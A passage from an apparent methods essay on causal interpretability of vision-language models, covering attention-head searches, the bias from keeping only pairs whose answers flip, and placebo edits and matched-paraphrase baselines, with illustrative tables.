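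As a check, Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search with the question fixed and the image changed, from a red strawberry to a blue one. Of the heads this picked out, 61% had also appeared in the first search, far more than chance would produce. But switching off the main group from each search had quite different effects:

| VLM | Question changed: memory answers altered, % | Question changed: picture answers altered, % | Image changed: memory answers altered, % | Image changed: picture answers altered, % |
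|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

Lietzow and colleagues read both searches as support for their conclusion, since no figure in the last column comes close to the lowest in the first. That is fair as a statement about size, but in three of the five models the pattern reverses, and the heads from the second search matter mainly for answers from the picture. A researcher who had run only that search would have reached a different conclusion about the same model, so the finding depends partly on the choice of what to vary.

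Changing the source of the images mattered less. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the first search on WHOOPS!, a set of synthetic pictures of odd scenes such as a snowplow clearing sand. The repeated search recovered 66 of the 74 heads in the main groups, despite having only 17 to 33 usable examples per model. This provides little evidence about the risks of image editing, though, because both runs used the same picture, and any artefact in it was present in both.

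Comparing these heads with older lists also requires checking which language model each model uses. Three of the head numbers for LLaVA-NeXT also appear in NOTICE's list for LLaVA-1.5, but this LLaVA-NeXT uses Mistral and LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna, so the same number refers to unrelated heads and the match is meaningless.

### Keeping only the pairs that change the answer

Many of these studies discard a pair if the model gives the same answer to both images. Wang and colleagues use a pair for patching only if the model answers correctly before the edit and differently after it. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* also requires different answers to the clean and corrupted inputs. This filter favours pairs in which an unintended change helped to flip the answer, as in the example of the fences beside the goats.

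Suppose a model is choosing between "red" and "green", and the edit has side effects unrelated to colour. These lower the lead of "red" by 2 points in half the pairs and raise it by 2 points in the other half, so they average to zero over all the pairs.

| Lead of "red" before the edit | True effect of the colour | Pairs that flip | Average drop, all pairs | Average drop, flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
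| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 50% | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 100% | 8 | 8 |

In the first row, the colour has no effect on the model's answers, but the filtered sample shows an effect of 2 points. In the second, the filter inflates the estimated effect by half. A component that carries only the side effects would have an average effect of zero over all pairs, but in both rows it would appear in the filtered patching map. In the third row, the colour is strong enough to flip every answer by itself, so the filter removes no pairs and leaves the estimate unchanged.

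Wang and colleagues don't say how many pairs their filter removed, so we can't tell which row their data resemble. Their inspectors had already rejected edits with visible changes outside the target, so the bias is probably smaller than in these examples.

A researcher can keep the filter and avoid most of the bias by editing each photograph twice, with different random noise in the generator. She uses the first version to decide whether the photograph stays in the sample, and the second as the corrupted image. If the side effects of the two versions are independent, those of the second will still cancel, and the measured effect in the second row will return to 4. Side effects that accompany every edit of that kind will remain.

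Lietzow and colleagues had a different selection problem. They needed images on which the model answered "blue" to one question and "red" to the other, but most models rarely answered "red" with a blue strawberry in view. Only 73 of 467 examples qualified for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest Qwen model, and 212 for the larger one. Both runs use the same image, so the filter doesn't favour bad edits. But the heads they found explain how a model answers from memory when it succeeds, which Qwen2.5-VL-3B did on fewer than one image in five.

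### How often would any change have altered the answer?

Even an unfiltered sample needs a baseline, because shifting an image by a few pixels can change some of a VLM's answers. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, studied this problem in text. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer on 14.1%.

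Yang and colleagues describe every such edit as a compound treatment: it changes the gender, but it also changes the words, and models react to both. They propose comparing each targeted edit with a harmless one of the same size. For prompt $p_i$, let $p_i'$ be the version with the swapped gender and $p_i''$ the paraphrase. The quantity to test is

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the model's answer probabilities are for two prompts. If gender matters beyond the wording, the average of $\Delta_i$ should be above zero.

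The sizes have to match because larger paraphrases change more answers. On one set of medical questions, rewording 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to re-examine a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of their 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller of two models.

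The simpler baseline of asking the identical question several times was not enough. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, the edit's effect exceeded the model's random variation between attempts, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

The test can detect real effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's, far above the baseline. In short biographies, changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds that a model would choose "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5. The swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, but it pushed the scores in a consistent direction. Two edits can therefore change the same number of answers even when only one has a systematic effect. For the same reason, the medical result of 14.9% against 14.1% doesn't rule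 out a gender effect, since counting changed answers could miss it.

### Placebo edits and placebo pairs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a car's colour affects a VLM's answer to "Is this a sports car?" They take 400 photographs of red cars and make three versions of each with the same editor. In one the car turns green. In the placebo edit the editor repaints the red car red. In the third, the editor repaints a shop awning that covers about as much of the picture as the car. Here are some invented results:

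| Edit | Answers changed | Average change in the lead of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Red car to green | 15% | −0.9 |
| Red car to red | 9% | −0.5 |
| Awning repainted | 12% | −0.1 |

Changing the car's colour changed 15% of the answers, but repainting the awning changed almost as many, so we can't attribute all 15% to the car's colour. The count also ignores the direction of the changes. The last column shows that repainting the awning pushes answers in both directions, while both edits to the car make "yes" less likely. More than half of the shift from recolouring the car appears even when the edited car stays red, perhaps because the editor dulls the paintwork. The remaining −0.4 is the best estimate of the effect of the colour. If the difference between the two car edits has a standard deviation of 3 across photographs, its standard error is $3/\sqrt{400} = 0.15$, so the effect is probably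 real but small.

The awning edit shows how sensitive the model is to any edit of that size, while the placebo shows what the editor does to a car besides changing its colour. The placebo works only if the editor repaints the car instead of copying the picture, so asking for a slightly different shade of red is safer. The researcher can also compare how much the pixels inside the car's outline changed, much as Yang and colleagues matched the number of tokens.

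Prabhu and colleagues used a placebo edit to test classifiers' answers. In activation patching, a researcher can also use the placebo edit as the clean image. The editor has then processed both images, so seams, decoder losses and watermarks appear in both runs and have little effect on the map.

Matched photographs allow a similar control. For NOTICE's puppy and goat, a placebo pair would be two different puppies lying on grass. SVO-Probes collected up to five pictures for each label, so it could supply such pairs. Any head with large effects on these pairs responds to something other than the animal's species. The effects will be positive for some pairs and negative for others, averaging about zero, so the researcher has to look at their size in each pair. But this control will not detect a head that responds to the hillside where goats usually appear instead of to the goat.
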